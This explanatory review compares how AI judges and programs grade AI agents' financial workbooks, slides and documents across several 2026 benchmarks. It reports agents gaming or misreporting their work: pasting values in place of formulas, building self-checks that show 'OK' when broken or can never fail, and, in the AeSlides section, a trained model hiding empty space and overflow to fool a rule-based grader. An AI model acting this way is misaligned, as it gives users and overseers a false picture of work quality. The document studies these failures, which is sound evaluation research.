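Agreement on individual criteria doesn't show whether the total score matches a banker's opinion of the whole file, so Lau and colleagues asked 21 bankers to rate files made by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 without using the rubrics. They collected 172 ratings. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives a breakdown of the ratings.

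| How close the file was to something they would send to their boss | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Sendable as it is | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

In 69% of cases, the bankers would still have worked from the agent's file instead of starting again.

Scores on the rubrics were also low. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, averaged 58 out of 100 but passed every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. Gandalf probably lowered that pass rate by failing some criteria that the files had met. If it wrongly failed each met criterion 6.7% of the time, independently, a flawless file with ten critical criteria would pass them all only about half the time. But the bankers' ratings don't depend on Gandalf, and no banker rated a file ready to send.

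Lau and colleagues also chose a cutoff score of 80 to separate acceptable files, those needing light edits at most, from the rest. Files scoring at least 80 were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as files scoring less. When two bankers rated the same file, the second was 3.68 times as likely to accept it if the first had, so the score predicted a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion did.

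More than half the time, raters still judged that a file that passed the threshold needed at least moderate edits. Only 13% of all ratings were acceptable, and the rate below the threshold can't be higher than that average, so the rate above it was at most 3.35 times 13%, or about 44%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same ratings, which tends to make the result look better.

In a separate blind test, bankers compared two agents' files for the same task. When GPT-5.4 was compared with Grok 4, bankers preferred the higher-scoring file overall 97.8% of the time, excluding ties. But GPT-5.4's average score was so much higher (58 against 31) that always choosing its file would probably have worked about as well. When GPT-5.4 was compared with Claude Opus 4.6, a much closer rival, bankers preferred the higher-scoring file 75.9% of the time. There were only 30 of these comparisons,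 so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 88%. On formatting alone, the scores did no better than chance (51.7%).

Some of the disagreement may reflect faults the bankers missed. Claude Opus 4.6's workbooks looked promising, but most of their key values were hardcoded. When the researchers asked the bankers about criteria they might have forgotten, many admitted they hadn't checked whether key values came from formulas.

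All these results are for models from early 2026. Toulon's *Frontier AI models are struggling* reports on a later Handshake test in which agents worked as junior bankers with simulated email and calendars. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well as any other model at the first attempt, but the models were still broadly unsuccessful.

### Whether 85% accuracy is enough for training

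Developers can also use a judge to train agents. A model makes several attempts at a task, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored above average. Lau and colleagues say that Gandalf is accurate enough for this because it exceeds a threshold of about 85%. They cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) for that figure, but the current version of that paper says it does not establish an accuracy threshold.

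Plesner and colleagues trained small models to write short Python programs, using reliable tests whose results they deliberately corrupted. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts, so that the best attempts looked worst. With 20% of groups reversed, the trained model's average score was within one percentage point of normal. With 30% reversed, it was about two points below normal. The margins of error allow for larger losses in both cases.

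The model can still learn because the reversals are random. If a share *p* of groups is reversed, the average training signal is

(1 − *p*) × correct signal − *p* × correct signal = (1 − 2*p*) × correct signal

At 15%, the signal is 70% as strong but still points the right way.

Randomly reversing individual test results 10% of the time did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.854, although the researchers ran this version only twice. Gandalf also makes mistakes on individual criteria, and in the first test it got about 12% of them wrong. But a rubric with 150 criteria averages out random mistakes better than the three tests per program in this experiment.

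The larger problem is that a judge's mistakes may be systematic. If it always passes a certain kind of hardcoded value, every attempt with that fault gets the same undeserved credit, and more training doesn't average the error away. Plesner and colleagues did not test persistent blind spots in a controlled way, but they tried two AI models as judges. The best score was 0.871 with the stronger judge and 0.704 with the weaker one, where it then declined even as that judge's own scores rose. The weaker judge had recognised more than 90% of the correct results, so that figure alone was a poor guide to its usefulness for training.

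In BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues used Gandalf's grades to train two small models on 80 tasks, then tested them on the other 20. The smaller model's average score rose from 0.01 to as much as 0.13 out of 1, and the larger model's from 0.03 to as much as 0.14. Gandalf's grades therefore contain a useful signal, at least for models that start near zero. The researchers saw no sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge, but Gandalf also graded the final test, so any fault it overlooks would not have lowered the scores.

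Dücker and colleagues note that, in training, a false alarm withholds credit from good work and may slow learning, whereas a missed error rewards the agent for its mistake. A stricter judge might therefore train better agents even if it were less accurate overall, but they did not test this.

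## Tests of a model judge on workbook logic in MBABench

Planting errors in a correct workbook can reveal faults that a judge and bankers both overlook, which comparing their assessments can't. Yen and colleagues ran this test for MBABench, a benchmark of financial-modelling tasks that first appeared in May 2026 under the name WorkstreamBench. They also compared the judge with experts on workbooks built by AI agents. MBABench-2.0 followed in October with a new judge and more thorough tests. In both projects, the judge caught nearly all the planted errors but missed a larger share of the faults in agents' workbooks.

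### Errors planted in correct workbooks

MBABench takes its tasks from financial-modelling competitions and a training programme for finance professionals. Its judge passes or fails each workbook on 17 criteria covering accuracy, formulas and format. In the first test, Yen and colleagues planted 54 errors of 15 types in the reference workbooks for seven of the tasks. The judge caught 50 of them.

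| Type of error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final calculation | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong starting value, wrong sign or unfinished work | 5 | 5 |
| Formula that breaks in unusual cases, such as division by zero | 7 | 7 |
| Formula with a faulty range | 6 | 6 |
| Hardcoded value | 5 | 5 |
| Logic that is hard to follow | 2 | 2 |
| Missing absolute reference | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong colours | 4 | 2 |
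| Other formatting errors | 17 | 17 |

An absolute reference is a cell reference fixed with dollar signs. Yen and colleagues give the example of a price list converting dollars to euros with an exchange rate in cell B1. The formula =B5*B1 is right in its own row, but copied one row down it becomes =B6*B2 and multiplies the next price by whatever B2 contains. Writing $B$1 prevents this. Yen and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't easily check these references, because a formula that nobody will copy works without dollar signs. But their judge missed both planted cases, although two are too few to show how often a judge would miss this fault.

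The test also couldn't measure false alarms, because it recorded only whether the judge found the planted errors.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

Two of the agents' workbooks contained faults that comparing values could not catch. In the first, the twelve-month earnings total mentioned earlier was correct even though its formula's range of quarters was off by one. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show how that can happen.

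| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Correct total (Q2 to Q5) | Agent's total (Q1 to Q4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 25.1 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 100.2 | 100.2 |
| After a revision to Q5 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 100.2 |

Both totals include Q2, Q3 and Q4, so they differ only by the gap between Q5 and Q1. A comparator passes the workbook as long as those two quarters are equal. After the revision, the agent's formula misses a $5 million fall. The MBABench judge read the formula, failed the workbook and described the answers as "coincidentally unaffected".

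The second case was a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. The web version of Claude ran the simulation outside Excel and pasted the results into the output columns as constants. The numbers were right, but nobody could trace how Claude had reached them. The judge failed this workbook too, because the core logic contained no formulas.

A simple program could have caught the pasted simulation by counting the formulas in the output columns, if someone had specified which columns should contain them. The off-by-one range is a better argument for using a model, because the cell contains a working formula and a grader has to know which quarters belong in the total to see that it is wrong. But Yen and colleagues chose both cases as notable successes, so the cases don't show how often the judge finds such faults.

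### Where the judge and the experts disagreed

For the second test, experts graded 24 workbooks from three agents on all 17 criteria, for a total of 408 verdicts. The judge agreed with 92% of them. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faults it caught and the share of sound work it passed, was 88%.

Yen and colleagues don't give a separate figure for missed errors, but one can be calculated from their published scores. By that calculation, the judge missed about 26 of the roughly 120 errors the experts found, or about a fifth. It raised only about eight false alarms.

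The detailed results show which criteria caused the 34 disagreements.

| Group | Verdicts | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 | 4 | 4% |
| Formulas | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Format | 192 | 24 | 13% |

Most of the disagreements were about presentation, on which experts may also disagree with each other. The judge matched the experts on 206 of the 216 verdicts on accuracy and formulas.

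Hardcoded values caused three of the ten disagreements about logic, although the judge had caught all five that the researchers planted. The experts and the judge never disagreed about absolute references. That may mean the agents used them correctly, or that both the experts and the judge missed the same faults.

For workbooks that came to more than two million characters as text, the judge received tools for looking up sheets and ranges. For smaller workbooks, it received the contents in a single prompt. It agreed with the experts on 90% of verdicts with the tools and 94% without them, but the same kind of calculation suggests that it missed about a sixth of the faults with the tools and about a third without them. Agreement was still higher without the tools because the smaller workbooks had fewer faults to miss. The estimates of missed faults are based on rounded scores and on only 11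 to 13 workbooks for each method.

### Twenty criteria for programs and 109 for a model

In MBABench-2.0, an agent receives only the inputs and instructions and has to build the whole workbook. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) describe 101 such tasks in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. They estimate that a modeller with at least three years' experience would need 33 hours for the longest task. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

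The rubric has 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every task. The other 36 apply only where relevant, such as when a model has to handle several business units. Because the tasks share one list, the researchers could test the judge on each criterion separately. BankerToolBench has a different rubric for each task, which makes that kind of test impractical.

Every agent also receives a short set of house standards like those a firm gives its staff, but never sees the rubric. The standards specify, for instance, that costs should be negative and typed inputs should be blue. Agents therefore don't lose marks for failing to guess a convention, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether an alternative is acceptable.

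Programs check 20 of the criteria, the most important being whether the final answers are right. Each task has a list of questions about the finished model, and a program compares the agent's answers with those from the reference workbook. The agent fails the criterion if even one number is wrong, missing or typed in rather than calculated. The program accepts answers that round to the right value or differ from it by at most one part in a million, which is far stricter than the 1% tolerance of SpreadsheetBench 2's comparator. But unlike that comparator, it doesn't need the agent's calculations to be in particular cells.

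Programs also check for things like hidden sheets and columns that are too narrow. The remaining 109 criteria go to the judge, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some require judgment, such as whether the row labels are clear. Others allow too many layouts for a fixed rule to cover, since an agent may put a unit one, two or three cells away from its number. The ban on typing numbers into formulas also has exceptions. A tax rate typed into a formula is a fault, but the 12 that converts years to months is not.

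The split between what the model judge checks and what programs check is not always easy to explain. The model checks whether a workbook displays error codes such as #REF!, which a program could find with a simple search. Programs check only the final answers among the 12 criteria in the highest of four importance levels.

A program that checks the final answers can't determine whether the formulas behind them are right. In the first MBABench, the model judged the calculations and could fail the off-by-one range even though the total was correct. The new rubric has no judged criterion that directly tests whether every formula calculates the right thing. It guards against wrong formulas mainly by using many questions, which the researchers drew at random from different results and periods. A wrong range is unlikely to give the right answer to all of them.

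In one task, *DayMonthYear*, the agent must forecast a company's finances day by day for ten years and answer 130 questions. Some costs are stated as a daily average but fall only on weekdays. A cost averaging $100 a day must be entered as $140 on each weekday for the week to total $700. An agent that enters $100 gets a weekly total of $500, and nothing in the workbook looks wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task because it had typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon as fixed values, and its model broke when key inputs changed substantially.

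Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt that failed on the final answers. The agent had misread the instructions in 44% of them and lacked professional judgment in 28%. On one *DayMonthYear* question, for instance, seven agents reported the balance of the company's share capital ($933.6 million) instead of the requested cash-flow movement ($26.4 million). In only 11% of the failures had the agent built the model wrongly despite clear instructions. The rest were mostly technical failures, such as blank answer cells.

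### Planted faults against real ones

Poeltl and colleagues built two workbooks for each of the 109 judged criteria. One clearly met the criterion, and the other contained a violation that was unambiguous but not obvious. The judge graded each workbook three times. Experts then graded 12 workbooks that agents had built, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with the judge's.

| | Planted violations | Agents' workbooks |
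|---|---|---|
| Workbooks | 218 | 12 |
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violations missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| False alarms, as share of met criteria | 0.31% | 1.82% |

The judge did worse on the agents' workbooks than on the planted test by every measure, and the planted test was easier in at least two ways. In the planted test, the judge considered one criterion at a time, whereas it works through about 100 in a single conversation when it grades an agent's workbook. The researchers had also used early runs of the planted test to improve the judge, for instance by adding notes to criteria it had misread, so they were partly testing it on examples they had used to tune it.

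The paper doesn't give the number of violations in the 12 workbooks, but the published rates determine it approximately. If *v* is the share of verdicts that concerned a real violation, then

3.6% = 11.1% × *v* + 1.82% × (1 − *v*)

which gives a *v* of about 19%. By this calculation, the workbooks contained about 220 violations. The judge missed roughly 25 of them, or two per workbook, and raised about 17 false alarms.

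The judge was right about 92% of the time when it reported a violation and about 97% of the time when it passed a criterion. It passed nearly 80 criteria per workbook, so it missed about two faults in a typical file.

The sample is small. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the share of missed violations could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%. The real uncertainty is greater because about 96 verdicts come from each workbook, so they are not independent. Poeltl and colleagues don't report how often their experts agreed with one another. If the experts missed a fault that the judge caught, it counted as a false alarm.

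The rates may also change as agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three model judges on code fixes from eight AI agents. The more problems an agent could solve, the more often the judges passed its faulty fixes, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A likely reason is that stronger agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest are harder to spot.

Something similar may happen with workbooks. Misreading or poor judgment was the cause in 85% of the attempts with wrong final answers from Claude and GPT agents, and in 52% of those from the weaker agents. A program catches such mistakes when they affect the final answers, but the judge has to find any that affect only the other criteria. The 11.1% rate comes from four agents of varying ability and may be too low for the best ones.

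### A pass mark that allows for false alarms

If the judge wrongly fails 1.82% of met criteria, its chance of passing all 109 judged criteria in a perfect workbook is 0.9818¹⁰⁹, or about 14%. A rule that required every criterion to pass would therefore reject most perfect workbooks.

Poeltl and colleagues instead allow a few violations at each level of importance, provided the final answers are all correct. The highest level has 11 judged criteria, and a workbook may have one violation there. For a perfect workbook, the chance of no false alarms is 0.9818¹¹, or 81.7%, and the chance of exactly one is 11 × 0.0182 × 0.9818¹⁰, or 16.7%. A perfect workbook therefore stays within the limit 98.4% of the time. The same calculation for the other levels gives the last column of the table.

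| Importance | Judged criteria | Violations allowed | Chance that a perfect workbook stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 98.4% |
| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 97.4% |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 99.7% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 94.6%, the figure in the paper.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent and equally likely on every criterion, and that the programs make no mistakes. It also takes the 1.82% rate from the 12 workbooks as exact. If the true rate were 3%, which such a small sample can't rule out, a perfect workbook would pass only about 82% of the time.

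A lenient rule also lets faulty workbooks through. A workbook with one ultra important violation can pass even if the judge catches the violation. A workbook with two should fail, but the judge will miss at least one of them about 21% of the time if it has an 11.1% chance of missing each. This ignores false alarms, which would lower the figure slightly. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

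They also calculate a weighted score out of 100, but it is a poor measure of whether a workbook is usable. An agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50, because many criteria concern structure and formatting.

### Whether majority voting would help

Grading each workbook three times and taking the majority verdict should remove most of a judge's mistakes if they are random, but it won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

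Poeltl and colleagues had the judge grade 90 agent-made workbooks three times. It gave the same verdict all three times on 90.0% of the criteria, almost exactly the rate expected if its mistakes were random. If each verdict had an independent 96.4% chance of being right, all three would agree about 90% of the time, whereas a judge that repeated all its mistakes would always agree with itself.

These figures also limit how often the judge could have made the same mistake all three times. When three pass-or-fail verdicts on a criterion are split, at least one is wrong. The verdicts split on 10% of the criteria, so at least 3.3% of all verdicts are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.6%, so mistakes made all three times account for at most 0.3 percentage points of it. On these numbers, majority voting would cut the error rate to 0.8% or less.

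But the two figures come from different sets of workbooks. The 3.6% error rate is from the 12 that experts graded, and the 10% is from the 90 that the judge graded repeatedly. If the judge was wrong 6% of the time on those 90, up to 2.7 points could be repeated mistakes, which voting would not remove.

The planted violations avoid this problem because the right answers are known. The judge was right all three times on 207 of the 218 workbooks and at least twice on 217, so majority voting would have left one mistake. However, the researchers had already looked for criteria that the judge kept misreading and added notes to correct the misreadings. That would remove repeated mistakes and leave mainly random ones.

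*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, cites a less encouraging experiment from 2024, in which GPT-4 and Claude caught very few of the real errors in other models' answers. Combining several attempts by the same judge did not help. Those models are far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result may no longer hold.

The evidence from MBABench-2.0 suggests that the judge's mistakes are random, but the researchers could settle the question by having the judge grade each of the 12 expert-graded workbooks three times.

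Random mistakes matter less when a developer compares agents than when a firm checks one file. A workbook's score typically varied by three points between gradings, but averaging over 101 tasks reduces that variation to about 0.3 points. The overall pass-or-fail result changed in only 1.5% of comparisons between gradings, but many workbooks fail on their final answers, which a program checks the same way every time.

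### A stricter judge and a test for favouritism

Poeltl and colleagues also regraded 303 workbooks from three agents with Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive judge. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order, and their scores had a correlation of 0.90. When the judges disagreed on a criterion, Fable reported a violation 60% of the time. Its scores were 1.9 points lower on average.

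When choosing a judge, the researchers had also found that stronger models reported more violations. Since GPT-5.6 Sol misses more violations than it reports falsely, some of Fable's extra reports are probably correct. But experts did not check them, and a stricter judge can also make more false reports. In the tests of Gandalf, the model that missed the fewest errors also raised the most false alarms. In the other 40% of the disagreements, Fable passed the criterion and Sol failed it, so Fable's reports did not include all of Sol's.

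The second set of grades made it possible to test whether judges favour models from their own company, as OpenAI's grader for GDPval may do. One of the three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another on Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If each judge favoured its own company's model, Astra's lead over Fable should have been larger under the OpenAI judge than under the Anthropic one.

| Judge | Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 |
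|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 11.28 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 11.58 points |

The lead was 0.30 points smaller under the OpenAI judge, well within the margin of error of 0.65. The test would almost certainly have detected favouritism worth several points, but it covers only one pair of agents and can't detect a preference that both judges share. Criteria such as whether negative numbers appear in parentheses probably leave less room for favouritism than GDPval's question of which file is better overall.

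### Judging extreme inputs without changing them

One of the ultra important criteria requires a workbook to keep working when someone substantially changes a key assumption, for example by halving revenue or tripling the life of a machine. The MBABench-2.0 judge assesses this by reading the formulas and reasoning about what would happen. It doesn't run the obvious test, which is to change the assumption, recalculate the workbook and look for errors.

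A judge can find some faults just by reading the workbook. In a company valuation, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the tax rate by dividing tax by pretax income, without handling a pretax income of zero. In that case the formula returns #DIV/0!, and the error spreads to the valuation. This fault is visible in a single cell. A judge would find it much harder to notice that a balance sheet stops balancing when a loan runs past the last column of the timeline, because that fault involves several sheets. A recalculation would show the imbalance immediately.

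A program could run such tests on many workbooks, since every agent starts with the same assumptions. Someone would have to decide which inputs to change and by how much, and workbooks in which an agent rearranged the assumptions would need separate treatment. Reading the formulas can also reveal a weakness that the chosen changes would not trigger, so it would be useful for a judge to run the tests and read the formulas.

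The researchers already had much of the software, since one of the systems they built for agents recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice after every formula change and returns the results to the model. But LibreOffice is not always a safe substitute for Excel. Some financial models contain deliberate circular references, in which interest depends on a debt balance that depends on interest. Yen and colleagues report that when an agent used LibreOffice to recalculate such a model, 1,044 error values appeared across 1,782 formulas. A grader with the same setup could fail a sound workbook.

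### Checks that show "OK" when they are broken

Agents often add their own checks to a workbook, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and combine them in a single flag on the cover. A reviewer in a hurry may look only at that flag. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks in which the flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken.

In a workbook by Grok 4.6, the flag used this formula:

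=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")

The formula uses COUNTIF to count the cells that contain "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. But a check that can't calculate shows an error code such as #VALUE!, which COUNTIF doesn't count.

| The 24 checks | Cells counted | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0 | OK |
| 23 pass and one fails | 1 | FAIL |
| 23 pass and one shows #VALUE! | 0 | OK |

The agent could have fixed this by counting the passes and showing "OK" only if there were 24. A grader can detect the fault by reading the formula, or by searching the sheet for error codes if the file contains calculated results, but not by checking that the flag shows "OK".

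Other checks calculate properly but can never fail. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. An average always lies within that range, so the check would pass even if the past figures were a poor guide to the future.

A useful check compares the result with something outside the calculation. In another task, an agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large. A check that the share never exceeded 100% would have caught the error.

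## Grading slides, reports and other laid-out files

The hardest faults to find in a workbook are usually in the formulas. Slides and reports can also go wrong when a program draws the page, a step called rendering. A Word file stores text and formatting instructions, and Word works out the line and page breaks when it opens the file. A PowerPoint file gives each text box a position and a size, but whether the text fits depends on the width of the letters.

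Substituting another font, as happens in GDPval's automated grader, can push text off a slide. If a font has no symbol for a character, a square may appear instead. In both cases the file is still valid, opens without an error, and lets a program extract every word, so a grader that reads only the text can't detect the problem.

### Fixed checks and separate judges in DuMateBench

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed checks with AI judges for different kinds of file. Its 200 tasks come from real users' sessions on DuMate, an agent platform, and include making a 20-slide deck and writing an investment report from a set of Word documents.

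A model drafted the fixed checks and people reviewed them. There are 1,257, or about six per task.

| What the check tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A required file exists | 482 | 38% |
| Required content is present | 459 | 37% |
| The file format is valid | 228 | 18% |
| The folders have the right structure | 34 | 3% |
| Forbidden content is absent | 21 | 2% |
| Other, more specialised requirements | 33 | 3% |

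None of these checks, except perhaps some of the specialised ones, tests what a page looks like. The benchmark counts a task as complete when it passes the fixed checks, so a deck with overlapping text on every slide could pass them all and count as complete.

Appearance is therefore mostly left to the judges. Text documents, presentations, spreadsheets, PDFs, images, audio and video each have their own judge, which receives the request, the agent's file and any relevant reference material. This material may be extracted text, document structure, formulas, rendered pages, images or sampled video frames, depending on the file. Niu and colleagues don't specify exactly which judge gets which form, so it is unclear whether the judge for Word files sees the rendered pages or only the text.

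A model also drafts the rubrics from the request, the fixed checks and a list of the reference material, before any agent has attempted the task. People then review whether each rubric is clear, covers the task and uses criteria a judge can assess. After that, the rubric stays the same for every agent. There are 454 rubrics, each for one file, with about five criteria on average.

The judge gives each criterion a score from 0 to 4, with a description for each level, and cites evidence. A program divides each score by 4 and takes a weighted average. The final score is 30% fixed checks and 70% judge:

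final score = 0.3 × share of fixed checks passed + 0.7 × judge's score

Suppose a deck passes every fixed check and its rubric has five equally weighted criteria. The judge gives the full 4 points on four criteria but 0 on readability, because text overlaps throughout and makes the deck impossible to present. The judge's score is 0.80, and the final score is 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86, slightly above the highest average of any system tested (0.855).

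If the judge can't assess a criterion from the material it received, the criterion scores zero. This prevents missing evidence from raising a score, but a fault in the conversion software can then lower the score of a good file.

The paper reports no comparison of its judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with human graders. People reviewed the rubrics but not the verdicts, so the judge's error rate is unknown and small score differences are hard to interpret. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, for example, the DuMate agent beat its closest rival by one point out of 100, on tasks taken from DuMate's own users.

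The benchmark also tests office documents less than its task descriptions suggest. Of the 454 rubrics, 108 are for plain-text Markdown files, the most common type, and only 45 are for Word files. PowerPoint and PDF are not among the six most common types.

### Making an agent look at its own pages

An agent can also render its files and inspect them before handing them over. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this with the long prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate in GDPval. If a check found a formatting fault, the agent had to fix it and repeat all the checks.

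| | Original prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that inspected images of their files | 15% | 97% |
| PDFs with stray black squares | Over half | None |
| PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |

The prompt's rules on characters and fonts may have removed the black squares, rather than inspection. The prompt banned a special non-breaking hyphen that displays badly on some computers, along with emojis and unusual bullet points, and recommended fonts that work on every system. An agent that follows those rules avoids most missing symbols without looking at a page. Since the prompt introduced the rules and inspection together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

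Nearly every agent looked at images of its PowerPoint pages, yet almost two thirds of the files still had serious errors. GPT-5 either didn't notice the errors or couldn't fix them. If it didn't notice them, a GPT-5 judge looking at the same images would probably miss many of them too.

Inspection also takes time. In one DuMateBench run, the agent generated 20 slides and then spent the rest of its 30 minutes checking for overflowing text, so it never exported anything.

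A program could detect many of these faults without a model. The prompt told the agent to write programs that check for blank pages, cut-off content and overlaps.

| Fault | Could a program detect it? |
|---|---|
| Character missing from the font | Yes, by checking which characters the font contains |
| Font that many computers lack | Yes, by comparing the file's fonts with a standard list |
| Blank page, or too many pages | Yes, after rendering |
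| Text or graphics past the edge of the page | Yes, from their positions after rendering |
| Overlapping text or graphics | Usually, but some overlaps are deliberate |
| Dark text on a dark background | Usually, by calculating the contrast |
| Diagram that looks amateurish | No |

### Rules against a model on slide layout

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared programs of this kind with AI models. Six people with experience of slide design labelled the faults in 2,068 slides. The table shows how often each grader would rate a randomly chosen faulty slide as worse than a randomly chosen sound one; guessing would score 50%.

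| Fault | Rules | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slide too tall or too wide | 77% | 56% |
| Too much empty space | 89% | 71% |
| Elements that overlap or overflow | 79% | 70% |
| Lopsided layout | 83% | 77% |

The rules did better on all four faults. GPT-5.2 accepted the shape of nearly every slide, even when a slide that should have been 16:9 was almost square.

To find overlaps, the program renders the slide and records the rectangle that each element occupies. It looks for rectangles that cross when neither element is part of the other, and for elements that stick out of their container or off the slide. To measure balance, it finds the visual centre of all the elements (*x*, *y*) and calculates its distance from the centre of the slide (*x*₀, *y*₀), with positions given as fractions of the slide's width and height:

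*d* = √( ((*x* − *x*₀) ÷ 0.05)² + ((*y* − *y*₀) ÷ 0.15)² )

A visual centre 5% of the width too far to the right gives a *d* of 1, while one 5% of the height too low gives only 0.33, because people notice sideways imbalance more than vertical imbalance.

These slides were web pages, which grow taller as an agent adds text. A PowerPoint slide has a fixed size, so extra text would run off the edge, and the rule about shape would matter less.

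Rules are also easy to exploit. When Pan and colleagues used them to train a model, it learned to put textured backgrounds behind empty areas so that the program no longer counted them as empty, and to hide overflowing content instead of shortening it. The researchers could see what had happened and changed the program, but it is harder to find and correct what a model judge misses.

### Pages that look right but are built wrong

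Rendering can also hide faults. If an agent types "1." and "2." in front of two paragraphs in a Word document, the page looks the same as one with a real numbered list. But the typed numbers won't update when someone inserts an item, just as a constant pasted into a spreadsheet in place of a formula won't update when the inputs change.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of detecting such faults in documents that AI agents had edited. Three people opened each document in Word and judged it, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The majority passed 167 documents and failed 91.

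The property check compares the properties Word stores for each object, such as whether a paragraph belongs to a list, with those in a reference document. The image comparison measures how similar the rendered pages are, on a scale where 1 means identical. The AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, could analyse the files with tools but did not have the reference document. The last column is calculated from the published error rates.

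| Grader | Missed errors (of 91) | False alarms (of 167) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property check | 5 | 28 | 87% |
| Word's feature for comparing documents | 2 | 100 | 60% |
| Image comparison, at least 0.99 | 41 | 27 | 74% |
| Image comparison, at least 0.999 | 7 | 46 | 79% |
| AI judge | 11 | 20 | 88% |

With the looser threshold, the image comparison passed almost half of the bad documents. With the stricter threshold, it caught most of them but also failed more than a quarter of the good ones. It still passed a document with the wrong header style, which both the people and the property check rejected.

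The AI judge agreed with people about as often as the property check did, and it doesn't need a reference, so it is more practical for new work. However, it missed twice as many errors. The property check's weakness is that it can reject a correct edit that differs from the reference. Word's comparison feature is an extreme case. It reported every edited SmartArt diagram as one deletion and one insertion, so it rejected all 13 that people had passed.

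Most of the benchmark's tasks involve a single edit to a short document created for the test, so a judge would probably miss more in a long report. The comparison also left out 41 documents that Word couldn't open or that failed checks of their file structure, problems that a program detects immediately.

### How closely model scores match people's

WordEval checked whether an edit was correct. Several other studies compare AI graders with people on the quality of whole slides and documents, which is more subjective.

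In *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people ranked five slide decks for each of 24 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash graded the same decks against a checklist of about 54 yes-or-no questions, plus one per slide on whether its content matched the source documents. *DocReward* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) isolated appearance by using documents with identical text but different layout and style. *InfoVis* (2026) covers slides that AI models made as images, and *SlideGen* (2025) tests a formula for layout quality.

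| Study | What people judged | Sample | Grader | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whole decks | 24 sets of five | Gemini 3 Flash, content questions only | 0.32 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whole decks | 24 sets of five | Gemini 3 Flash, presentation questions only | 0.63 |
| Liu and colleagues | Layout and style | 1,443 pairs | GPT-5 | 69% of pairs |
| *SlideGen* | Layout | 13 decks, 40 raters | Formula | 0.82 |
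| *InfoVis* | Following the request, and visual appeal | 36 requests, 548 pairs | GPT-4.1 | 91% of pairs |

The decimals are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For five decks, the correlation is 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 20. If a judge swaps the first and third decks, each is two places off, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 8 ÷ 20, or 0.6.

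In PresentBench, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with people's when it used the full checklist, compared with 0.66 between people. Leaving out all the questions about content raised the correlation to 0.63, and leaving out only those about unsupported claims raised it to 0.67, slightly above the human figure. (The paper's labels for these two partial checklists appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow its tick marks.)

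A grader should still take invented facts into account. People typically spent about three minutes ranking five decks, and Chen and colleagues think they were unlikely to have checked the facts against the source documents, which average 34 pages. A deck's appearance is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Of the eight slide-making systems tested, Gamma scored highest on faithfulness to the sources and second lowest on visual design.

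GPT-5's 69% on documents is well below the level of the human annotators, whose Cohen's kappa of 0.83 corresponds to agreeing on about 92% of pairs if either document is equally likely to win. A model that Liu and colleagues trained for this task reached 82%. Some of its advantage may come from recognising which document a person made, because its training data always ranked an original human document above AI-made versions of it, and the test also contains human documents.

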